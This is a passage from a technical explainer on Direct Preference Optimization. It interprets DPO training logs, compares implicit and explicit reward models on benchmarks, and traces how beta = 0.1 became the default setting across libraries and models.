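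| 1,700 | 0.88 | 0.533 | 0.475 | −0.82 | −2.18 | 1.37 | 76.8% |
| 2,000 | 1.03 | 0.070 | 0.499 | −1.49 | −3.53 | 2.04 | 77.9% |
| 3,900 | 2.01 | 0.024 | 0.562 | −2.97 | −5.58 | 2.61 | 78.3% |
| End | 3 | 0.005 | 0.698 | −5.04 | −8.84 | 3.80 | 79.3% |

The rewards are easier to interpret after dividing by β. A chosen reward of −5.04 is a log-ratio of about −61 nats, so the policy is typically about 10^26 times less likely than the reference to write the chosen response. The log-probability of the rejected responses has fallen by about 107 nats. Dividing by β also makes runs with different β comparable, because a reward of −5 at β = 0.01 would mean a fall of 500 nats.

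The log also contains the policy's average log-probability for chosen responses, which is −343.7 at the end. Adding back the 60.7 nats gives −283.0 for the reference model. The same calculation at step 100 also gives −283.0, as expected for a frozen model. This agreement confirms the value of β and shows that the logged figures are sums over whole responses. Hugging Face now describes them as the average log-probability assigned to "the tokens", which a reader could mistake for a per-token average.

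The final row looks contradictory. The policy ranks 79% of the held-out pairs correctly, with an average margin of 3.8, but its loss is slightly higher than 0.693, the loss of a policy with no DPO training. If every pair had a margin of 3.8, the loss would be 0.022.

This happens because a correctly ordered pair can lower the loss by at most 0.693 from its starting value, however wide the margin, while the loss on a wrongly ordered pair grows without limit and roughly equals the size of the margin when that margin is large. Suppose that 79% of pairs have a margin of +5.7 and the other 21% a margin of −3.3. The average margin is then 3.8 and the average loss 0.70, nearly all of it from the 21%. Halving every margin would leave the accuracy at 79% and cut the loss to 0.43. The final policy is overconfident, since a margin of 3.8 corresponds to a 98% preference but the policy orders only 79%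 of pairs correctly.

The table shows that the evaluation loss was lowest at step 1,700, near the end of the first epoch. Between steps 1,900 and 2,000, as the second epoch began, the training loss fell from 0.47 to 0.07 because the policy had already trained on these pairs. From step 1,700 to the end, the held-out margin almost tripled, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which may be noise. Every logged accuracy is a multiple of 1/512, which suggests a sample of 512 pairs and a standard error of about 1.8 points.

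Training past step 1,700 may still have improved the model's chat performance. With β = 0.1, Tunstall and colleagues' model also overfitted strongly, reaching near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch, yet its best MT-Bench score came from three epochs of DPO. Longer DPO training hurt only when the supervised stage had lasted more than one epoch. But a model can score well on chat and still get worse at other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) lists 36% for Zephyr's supervised model and 13% for the released DPO model. It isn't clear from these scores whether the extra epochs caused the drop, so when the evaluation loss starts to rise, it is worth keeping the earlier checkpoint and comparing it with the final one on the intended tasks.

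## Using the implicit reward to score responses

The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". After training, the policy and its reference can together score any response, including one that a person or another model wrote. Theorem 1 guarantees that some policy has an implicit reward equivalent to the true one, but a policy trained on a finite set of preference pairs may still rank new responses poorly.

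### Ranking answers to one prompt

Responses to the same prompt can be ranked by their log-ratios, highest first. β multiplies every log-ratio by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect the order, and *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, omits β from its scoring formula.

A predicted probability does need β. The 12-nat gap in the earlier worked example gives a 77% predicted preference with β = 0.1, but 53% with β = 0.01 and 97% with β = 0.3. Only the β used in training gives the probability that the loss was computed from.

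β can also affect the ranking through the policy that it helps to train. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tried several values when they trained Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback. At a learning rate of 10^−6, accuracy on held-out pairs after one, two and three epochs was 78.1%, 80.5% and 79.7% with β = 0.03, and 79.1%, 79.2% and 80.4% with β = 0.1. They chose 0.03, but the best results for the two values are practically equal.

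### Leaving out the reference

Developers don't always say which reference model they used. When the reference is missing, *RM-Bench* (2024) and *Reward Auditor* (2025) set π_ref(y|x) to 1 for every response. No real distribution could do that, but it makes log π_ref zero, so the score is the policy's log-probability.

Scoring responses by the policy's log-probability alone favours short and predictable text. Suppose a short answer has a log-probability of −30 under the policy and −25 under the reference, and a long one has −180 and −190. The short answer scores 150 nats higher under the policy alone, but the long answer has the higher implicit reward because its log-ratio is 15 nats higher.

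*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measured how accuracy changed for 14 DPO models when the reference model was left out. Average accuracy fell by between 4.5 and 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on safety pairs, by 10 to 49 points, while accuracy on reasoning barely fell for any model and rose for most. Many of the reasoning pairs are two pieces of code that differ by only a token or two, so there is probably less for the reference to correct. Using a similar but different base model as the reference was worse than using none, and reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing.

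Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) report an exception in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They built a scorer for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and omitting the reference model lowered its accuracy little or not at all. The result is worth testing before relying on it. Lack of memory is a weak reason to omit the reference, because the two models can run one after the other.

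### DPO models on RewardBench

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, so random guessing gets 50% of the pairs right. The overall score also includes older preference test sets, at half weight.

Tülu 2 with 70 billion parameters, one of the strongest DPO models in the comparison, scored 76.1. The leader, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 with only 8 billion parameters. It is an explicit reward model, which means it has a separate output for the reward. The gap was wider on the older test sets, where Tülu 2 got 52.8%, hardly better than chance, and the leading explicit models got between 71% and 75%. Some explicit models had trained on data from the same sources as these test sets, but the Starling models hadn't, and the 34-billion-parameter Starling model reached 71.4%.

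These models differ in more than how they compute a reward. ArmoRM starts from Llama 3 and Tülu 2 from the older Llama 2. Training data also has a large effect on scores. Two versions of Zephyr that differed only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety.

The gap has persisted in newer models. In *RMGAP*, which tests whether reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B averaged 55.4. Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit model also based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 68.0, and its Qwen3 version averaged 70.0. The training data again differed, so these scores are better evidence of which model to use for scoring than of why it scores better.

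### Training both kinds on the same pairs

Lin and colleagues removed most of these differences. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on the same preference data, using one of three datasets at a time. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

On the held-out pairs, the explicit model did better in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, it did better in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. For example, with Gemma-7B trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the implicit model did better on the held-out dialogues (75.3% against 71.7%) but worse on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

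The five datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each difference separately. In one experiment, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 models write new responses. The implicit reward did worse in both.

Three points may not sound like much, but the scores matter most on unfamiliar text, which a policy keeps producing as it trains.

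### Reliance on particular tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the specific tokens in a response. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the response, a vector the network produces after reading it. Training on a pair raises the score of any other response whose vector is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. These vectors largely encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of a good answer usually rises too.

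The implicit reward depends on next-token probabilities, which must sum to 1. Suppose a one-word answer can be "agree" (probability 0.4), "concur" (0.3), "disagree" (0.2) or "dissent" (0.1), and a training pair prefers "agree" to "disagree". If the hidden representations stay fixed, a small update raises the raw score of "agree" by one unit, lowers that of "disagree" by one unit and leaves the other two unchanged. After normalization, the log-probability of "agree" has risen by 0.8 units, that of "disagree" has fallen by 1.2, and those of "concur" and "dissent" have each fallen by 0.2. "Concur" has become less likely even though it means the same as the chosen word, and its probability relative to "dissent" hasn't changed.

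Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model ranks pairs of tokens missing from the training set no better than chance, however long it trains. In the same setting, an explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

Their clearest experiment uses prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which were always the chosen ones, and four expressing disagreement. After training, four small language models ranked these responses perfectly with either kind of reward. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, preferring the wrong paraphrase almost every time. This is worse than the one-token theorem predicts. In longer responses, a different word in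 a similar context can lower the reward.

This experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but there were only eight distinct responses to learn from, so the results give little indication of how large the effect usually is. A more realistic test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table lists their average accuracies.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
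| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did badly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, they did as well as the explicit models or better, but that advantage may not be reliable. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, and the implicit model scored 71.7%. When they used training data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots, the implicit model scored 73.6% and the explicit model 62.0%.

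A popular alternative explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, while an explicit one only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. A Pythia-1B model trained as an implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it never generated a correct cycle.

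A policy's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never produces a correct response. A reward margin of δ between the two groups need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct response once in 10^12 attempts, correct responses can therefore remain very rare after training.

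### Scores for single tokens

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so each token has a score of its own:

β log(π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t))

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. The original derivation treats the whole response as one decision and gives these parts no separate meaning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with each token as a decision. Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding it. V*(s) is the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can obtain from s onwards. For the optimal policy,

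β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

A token's score is thus its own reward plus the change in the value expected from the rest of the response. This quantity is called an advantage in reinforcement learning. The title's Q* is the corresponding value after choosing a particular token. Adding up the scores cancels the intermediate values, and the value at the end is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus V*(x). V*(x) depends only on the prompt and plays the same role as β log Z(x).

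In principle, labels on whole responses are enough to teach a model which tokens were good or bad. But a low score doesn't show that a token is bad in itself, because the token may only make a good continuation harder.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used the implicit reward to score individual tokens, with a Pythia-2.8B model trained on Reddit summaries. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores changed mainly at these two errors. This is encouraging, but it is a hand-picked example and doesn't measure how reliably the scores locate errors.

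They also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. According to the theory, searching for text that is likely under the optimal policy is the same as searching for high reward with a KL penalty. Keeping five partial responses instead of one improved win rates by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, a sign of over-optimisation.

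Token scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compares the sizes of these scores at successive checkpoints with their sizes at the end of training. The rank correlation rises during the run, but the overlap between the sets of tokens with the largest 20% of scores remains limited. The tokens that seem most important at one checkpoint may therefore be quite different a little later.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

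A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Step labels take a lot of work to produce. One common method samples several continuations from every step and counts how many reach the right answer, so a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 samples. Yuan and colleagues avoid the need for step labels by training an implicit reward on whole solutions and adding up the token scores within each step.

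Their justification is a formula for the score of a partial solution, written here as q:

q = β log E[exp(r_θ(y)/β)]

where r_θ is the implicit reward of the finished solution y and E averages over ways in which the reference model might complete it. This holds exactly for any two language models, even untrained ones, because it follows from the definition of the log-ratio. It makes the step scores consistent with the score of the whole solution, but training still has to make that score accurate.

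β determines what kind of average this is. Suppose a correct solution has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a bad step cuts the reference's chance of finishing correctly from 50% to 10%. The expected reward falls by 0.4. The partial score falls by only 0.16 with β = 0.1 and by 0.08 with β = 0.05, because a small β gives most of the weight to the best continuations. As β grows, the fall approaches 0.4.

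Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β = 0.05 on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They used the model to choose among sampled solutions to problems from the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. It did better than their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which learns from sampled continuations, although collecting Math-Shepherd's step labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes. Adding those step labels to the implicit model's training didn't help. Both DPO's loss and a cross-entropy loss worked, and the cross-entropy loss needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution instead of pairs.

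Better scoring didn't make the models better at solving problems. The only version that got better at solving them was the worst at scoring, which fits the result on Hamiltonian cycles.

Later methods avoid step labels in other ways. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several, including FreePRM, which estimates them from whether the final answer is correct. PRIME, a 2025 method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), uses implicit step rewards during reinforcement learning and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions. That should help with unfamiliar responses, since the reward model trains on the kind of text it has to score. But the same survey explains that adding up imperfect step rewards can amplify their errors, and the policy may learn to exploit steps that are scored too high.

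### Labelling new pairs

Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could label its own data, which would make it possible to use prompts without human judgements. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, ranks responses by implicit reward, turns the ranking into new preference pairs and runs DPO again. It adjusts the rewards to remove a length bias and reuses earlier training data (experience replay) to maintain the quality of the pairs. Without outside feedback, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 8% for every base model they tried.

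Part of such a gain could come from a weaker KL penalty. Suppose the first round reaches its optimum, π_ref exp(r/β) up to a constant, and the second round uses that policy as its reference. If the new labels follow the policy's own implicit reward, the second optimum is π_ref exp(2r/β), the same policy that a single round with half the β would produce. A fair test of self-labelling should therefore include an ordinary DPO run with a smaller β.

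A test of the implicit reward as a scorer should also include a separate reward model for comparison. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair. The length-controlled win rate was 10.1% after the original DPO training. Two rounds with the implicit reward as the labeller raised it to 11.1%, and two rounds with an explicit reward model raised it to 13.9%. Both labellers had learned from UltraFeedback, so the explicit model's advantage didn't depend on extra labels.

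## How β = 0.1 became the default

The derivation of DPO works for any positive β, so someone has to choose a value. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their work and 0.5 for one task. Most DPO software has kept 0.1 as the default.

### The original experiments

In the film-review experiment, GPT-2-large had to continue a review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens. Rafailov and colleagues trained it using DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's KL divergence from the reference and its average reward under the sentiment classifier that had labelled the pairs. They also ran PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the other methods with their own settings, for 22 runs in all.

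DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. This is good evidence that DPO optimises the KL-penalised objective efficiently on a small task with clean labels, but it doesn't support choosing 0.1 over the other three values, because changing β mostly moves the policy along the same trade-off between reward and divergence. Choosing a point on that trade-off requires deciding how much divergence is acceptable, which Rafailov and colleagues don't do. They also tested nothing below 0.05 or between 0.1 and 1, so the grid leaves out the 0.5 that they used for summarisation.

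The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. PPO did best at this temperature. At high temperatures its performance could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. Rafailov and colleagues give no reason for using a β of 0.5 in this experiment and say that they "did not meaningfully tune" β, so these results may understate what DPO can do.

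They also asked people to compare each alternative's summaries with those of PPO at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each alternative won.

| | DPO, temperature 0.25 | Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, asked for a concise summary | 54% | 32% | 12% |
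| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |

With 272 responses, the standard error on the 58% is about 3 points if the votes are independent, so people probably preferred DPO. GPT-4 favoured PPO under the simple prompt and DPO under the one that also asked for concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements 67% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (65%). But the change of wording moved DPO's win rate by 7 points, more than the 4-point gap between DPO and PPO in the main summarisation result. Anyone who tunes β on win rates from a model judge could easily fit it to the wording of the judge's prompt.

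The same two policies summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the articles' own summaries and PPO won 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO transferred better, although PPO had also trained on extra Reddit prompts without labels. A β of 0.5 may have helped by keeping the policy close to the supervised model, but no run used another β for comparison.

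That leaves single-turn dialogue as the only experiment on human preferences that used β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contains about 170,000 dialogues. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the responses people had chosen in the dataset. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. There was no real comparison with PPO, because the public PPO model they tried did no better than the original Pythia-2.8B. DPO's win rate also dipped slightly during training, and they asked whether this was over-optimisation but didn't test a larger β to find out.

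Appendix B sets the default β to 0.1 "unless noted otherwise", and the exception is summarisation, which uses 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues present the lack of tuning as an advantage of DPO, which is reasonable because PPO had a reputation for needing a lot of it. As a result, though, the paper's evidence for 0.1 on human preferences comes from one model, one dataset and one value of β.

### From two values to a range

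In the README of their code, Rafailov and colleagues tell users to set β themselves and call 0.1 to 0.5 "a good starting point". The paper's experiments on human preferences used two values, 0.1 and 0.5. The example commands train Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Anthropic dialogues, both with β = 0.1. One command includes a directory name dated 21 June 2023, within weeks of the paper. DPO training of the smaller model took 2 hours 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Testing four values of β would therefore have taken 11 hours, so training time can't explain the lack of a comparison at this size.

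TRL, Hugging Face's training library, brought DPO to many more users. In an early version of the TRL documentation, Hugging Face passes `beta=0.1` to the trainer in the example and describes β as "typically something in the range of 0.1 to 0.5". The numbers match those in the README, but there they were a starting point for a search, whereas a user can adopt a typical value without searching. In a later version, Hugging Face moved β into a configuration object and kept both the example and the sentence.

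Other developers copied the code along with its comments. The DPO loss in Model Zoo, a library from the AI chip maker Cerebras, contains the same sentence word for word, under a header that names TRL's trainer file as the basis, and its default is also 0.1. The documentation for *DPOLoss* in PyTorch's torchtune library gives the same default and links to the TRL code on which its developers based the loss. The agreement between the three libraries is therefore no stronger evidence for 0.1 than TRL's choice alone.

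According to the rest of the copied sentence, the reference model stops affecting the loss as β approaches zero. This is correct, at least for the direction of the update, because with a tiny β the weight on each pair stays near 0.5 whatever probabilities the reference gives. But the sentence describes a limit and doesn't specify how small β can get before this becomes a problem, so it isn't a reason to keep β at 0.1 or above.

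### Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3

DPO became popular only in the autumn of 2023, when Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models "opened the floodgates" for research on preference training, as Lambert puts it.

Tunstall and colleagues published Zephyr in October 2023. They kept β at 0.1 but halved the DPO paper's learning rate and batch size. The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares responses with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2 Chat scored slightly higher, with 92.7% against Zephyr's 90.6%. A typical training run for Zephyr took two to four hours on 16 A100s, which meant that many university groups could use the method.

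People understandably copied the whole recipe. Tunstall and colleagues compared training stages and numbers of epochs, but they report no comparison between values of β. Much of the score also came from the base model, Mistral 7B, which was the best of its size at the time, and from supervised fine-tuning, which alone had already brought the model to 6.64.

Zephyr wasn't an independent test of TRL's default either. Its developers worked at Hugging Face and trained it with TRL. Kashif Rasul, whom Hugging Face credits with contributing the DPO trainer to TRL, is also one of Zephyr's authors. The same group thus released the software that made 0.1 easy to use and the model that made it look successful within months of each other.

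Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed in November 2023, and Meta used DPO for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models in 2024. Both developers set β to 0.1. Tülu 2 showed that DPO with this value could work on a model with 70 billion parameters, far more than the 6 billion of the original experiments, but a good model trained with one β can't show that another β would have made it worse. Lambert's book adds Nemotron-4 340B to the list of well-known models that used DPO or one of its variants. SLiC-HF, a related method, came out before DPO but failed to catch on, which he attributes to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". The same combination could also explain why DPO's default settings caught on.

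### The Zephyr recipe with β = 0.01

Tunstall and colleagues refer readers to Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook, a public repository of training recipes, for Zephyr's full settings. The recipe there eventually used a β of 0.01, a tenth of the paper's value.

The discrepancy confused users. A user named eengad, in *Question*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, asked the developer of a small model trained in the style of Zephyr whether its β was 0.1, which eengad took to be the handbook's default. The developer answered that it was 0.01, as in the "original recipe", and linked to the line in the handbook's configuration file. He thought that a newer recipe used 0.05. So within a short exchange about a single recipe, three values came up, and the one that eengad assumed was the one from the paper. (The model in question, based on Gemma 2B, had gained little from DPO. Its MT-Bench score was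 4.35, against 4.22 after supervised fine-tuning.)

Tunstall and his co-author Edward Beeching also gave a public workshop on DPO. Its notebook again uses β = 0.01, according to a participant's post in the DeepLearning.AI forum thread *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*. The learning rate is 5 × 10^−6, ten times the Zephyr paper's, but the notebook trains only a small set of added weights (an adapter), which usually calls for a higher rate.

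None of these pages explains the change. The developers may have found that 0.01 worked better, or it may have suited a different version of the data or the code. "Trained with the Zephyr settings" could therefore refer to either value. The difference matters because, for a given reward margin, β = 0.01 requires a log-ratio gap ten times as large as β = 0.1 does. A search for the model's β will also mostly find its full name, Zephyr-7B-beta, where "beta" is a version label unrelated to the coefficient.

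Researchers who proposed changes to DPO were also moving to lower values. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists TRL settings for reproducing published work, and 14 of its entries for the DPO trainer specify a β:

| β | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1 |

Five methods, including DPO itself, use a β of 0.1, and none uses a higher value. This count is only a rough guide, because some of the methods have other loss functions in which β plays a somewhat different role. A few stay close to ordinary DPO. TR-DPO, which moves the reference model towards the policy during training, uses a β of 0.05. WPO, which gives more weight to pairs the policy is likely to generate, uses 0.01, as does a method that adds a small amount of supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss. Robust DPO, which corrects for wrong labels, uses 0.1.

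Eleven of the 14 papers date from 2024, and the latest came out that August, 15 months after DPO. By then, the supposedly typical range of 0.1 to 0.5 no longer described researchers' practice well, since most of the values in the index are below 0.1.

The index's entry for DPO gives β = 0.1 as the paper's setting and omits the exception for summarisation. Someone who follows it to reproduce the comparison with PPO on Reddit posts will use a β of 0.1, when the paper used 0.5.

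### Where 0.2 comes from

A β of 0.2, which some users think is another standard value, has no single identifiable origin. Neither Rafailov and colleagues nor Tunstall and colleagues used it, and the early TRL documentation gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 without singling out 0.2.

EasyDeL, a training library for the JAX framework, sets β to 0.1 by default, but the usage example in its source code sets it to 0.2. The example seems intended to show how to change the setting, and it includes no reason for choosing 0.2.

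Another model on Hugging Face, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2*, was trained with Zephyr's learning rate. On held-out pairs, its accuracy was 76.6%, and its average rewards were −3.22 for chosen responses and −7.34 for rejected ones. Dividing these rewards by β gives log-ratios of about −16 and −37 nats. The run with β = 0.083 discussed earlier, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.083*, ended at −61 and −107 nats, so the policy with the larger β stayed much closer to its reference. The comparison is loose because the two runs started from different supervised models.

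The evaluation loss at β = 0.2 was 0.79, above the 0.693 of an untrained policy, and the average margin was 4.1. As with the other run, the policy was overconfident on the pairs it ranked wrongly. Users were probably trying several values, since 0.083 is an unusual choice, and 0.2 may have been another of these trials. Even if it wasn't, training one model at 0.2 doesn't amount to recommending that value.

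Confusion between β and other settings might explain part of the impression. PPO and its successors limit each update with a clipping parameter, which Hugging Face's index lists as 0.2 for DAPO, a reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. The index also lists a method for training models on images and text that combines the DPO loss with two others and gives one of them a weight of 0.2.

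A β of 0.2 is also acceptable. It keeps the model somewhat closer to the reference than 0.1 does, and it falls within the range that Rafailov and colleagues suggested as a starting point. But using it requires a justification, because it isn't established practice.

### Comparison with PPO's KL coefficients

DPO took its β from the RLHF objective, so the default of 0.1 could also have come from PPO practice. The PPO projects described earlier used coefficients between 0.02 and 0.1, which match the default only loosely. The highest, used for news summaries in 2019, applied to rewards with a variance of 1. Rafailov and colleagues don't cite any of these projects as the reason for their default. In the film-review experiment, they controlled their own PPO runs with target divergences, so there was no fixed coefficient to reuse for DPO.

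The closest comparison is on Reddit summarisation, where Stiennon and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues trained models on the same human judgements. Both fitted a Bradley–Terry model, and neither group describes rescaling the spread of the rewards afterwards, so the two coefficients should be on roughly the same scale. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 with PPO, while Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5, ten times as large, with DPO.

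In theory, if one summary has a reward 1 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in its favour by e^2, about 7, with β = 0.5 and by e^20, about 485 million, with β = 0.05. Real policies stop far short of this optimum, especially at small β, and the two projects also differed in their models and training lengths, so neither group was necessarily wrong. But the comparison shows that people had no settled value for this penalty, even on one dataset, which makes it unlikely that DPO's 0.1 reflects accumulated experience with PPO.

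The coefficient is also easier to check in PPO. A developer who sees the measured KL divergence rising too fast can increase the penalty. Ordinary DPO generates no text during training, and the metrics that Hugging Face lists for TRL's DPO trainer include rewards, margins and log-probabilities, but no KL divergence. A user can leave β at 0.1 for a whole run without seeing how far the policy has moved in KL divergence, the quantity β is meant to penalize.

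KL penalty coefficients in reinforcement learning have since fallen. Hugging Face's index lists 0.03 for RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO from 2024, and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. It lists zero for DAPO and several other recent methods, which removes the penalty. These low values don't justify setting β to 0.001 in DPO, because much of this training rewards answers that a program can check, and such a reward is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Setting β to zero in DPO would also make the loss constant, so the policy would learn nothing.

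### Defaults in 2026

Open-source libraries still mostly set β to 0.1. In TRL, which was at version 1.10 by August 2026, the DPO trainer defaults to a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10^−6, as in the DPO paper. The example in *DPO Loss*, a documentation page for the newer library Twinkle, also uses 0.1, as does the example command in Thinking Machines' DPO guide.

Commercial services have been more willing to set β below 0.1. Anyscale's *preference tuning*, a 2024 guide to fine-tuning on the company's cloud platform, uses 0.01 in its example configuration. As of November 2026, AWS's *DPO*, the page on DPO in the Amazon SageMaker documentation, also uses 0.01 in its example and limits β to between 0.001 and 0.1.

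| Software | β |
|---|---|
| TRL, from Hugging Face | 0.1 by default |
| torchtune, from PyTorch | 0.1 by default |
| Model Zoo, from Cerebras | 0.1 by default |
| EasyDeL | 0.1 by default, 0.2 in an example |
| Twinkle | 0.1 in an example |
| llmforge, from Anyscale (2024) | 0.01 in an example |
| SageMaker, from AWS | 0.01 in an example, 0.1 at most |

The β range that SageMaker allows overlaps with the range in the early TRL documentation only at 0.1, which TRL's developers presented as the low end of normal use and AWS treats as the upper limit. Customers using this SageMaker service can't reproduce the DPO paper's summarisation experiment, because it needs a β of 0.5.

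AWS also calls the setting `adam_beta`. The name is unfortunate because Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, has two beta parameters of its own, usually around 0.9 and 0.999. In TRL's configuration, these are `adam_beta1` and `adam_beta2`, separate from DPO's `beta`. Someone copying settings between the two systems could easily use the wrong beta, although SageMaker's upper limit should catch a value of 0.9.

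Descriptions of β can also mislead. AWS calls it an "inverse temperature" that controls how strongly the model enforces preference rankings, while the early TRL documentation calls it a temperature. Both terms are correct, but they apply to different formulas. In the optimal policy, π_ref exp(r/β), the reward is divided by β, so β is a temperature and a higher value gives a milder preference for high-reward responses. In the loss, β multiplies the log-ratio gap inside the sigmoid, as an inverse temperature would. A reader of AWS's description might raise β to make the model follow the preferences more closely, but this usually keeps the model closer to the reference. TRL's current parameter description is clearer, stating that a higher β means less deviation.

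A further problem is that TRL applies its default to more than one loss. The same `beta` setting serves over a dozen loss types, and 0.1 means something different in several of them:

- With the hinge loss, which stops training on a pair once the gap is large enough, β is the reciprocal of the required gap. The default therefore asks for 10 nats.
- With IPO, which steers the gap towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow, the target is 1/(2β), or 5 nats.
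- With length-normalised DPO, each log-ratio is first divided by the number of tokens in the response. A gap of 20 nats between two responses of 200 tokens becomes 0.1, and multiplying by β = 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.01, so the loss barely changes.

Length-normalised DPO needs a much larger β for this reason, as the settings for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 show. But Hugging Face's index entry for Tülu 3 selects the length-normalised loss without specifying β, so a user who copies it will get the default of 0.1 without warning.

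### Evidence, early success or copying

A β of 0.1 may have become the default because researchers found by experiment that it works best, because the early models that used it were so good that others adopted their settings, or because developers simply copied it from one code base to the next.

Of the possible explanations for the default, experiment has the least support. The only sweep in the DPO paper compared training methods on film reviews, its main summarisation result used 0.5, and Tunstall and colleagues published no comparison of β for Zephyr. They halved the learning rate, and Meta raised it for Llama 3, so people were evidently willing to change DPO's settings when they had a reason to. β may have stayed the same because 0.1 was already good, but nobody in this early period published the runs that would show it.

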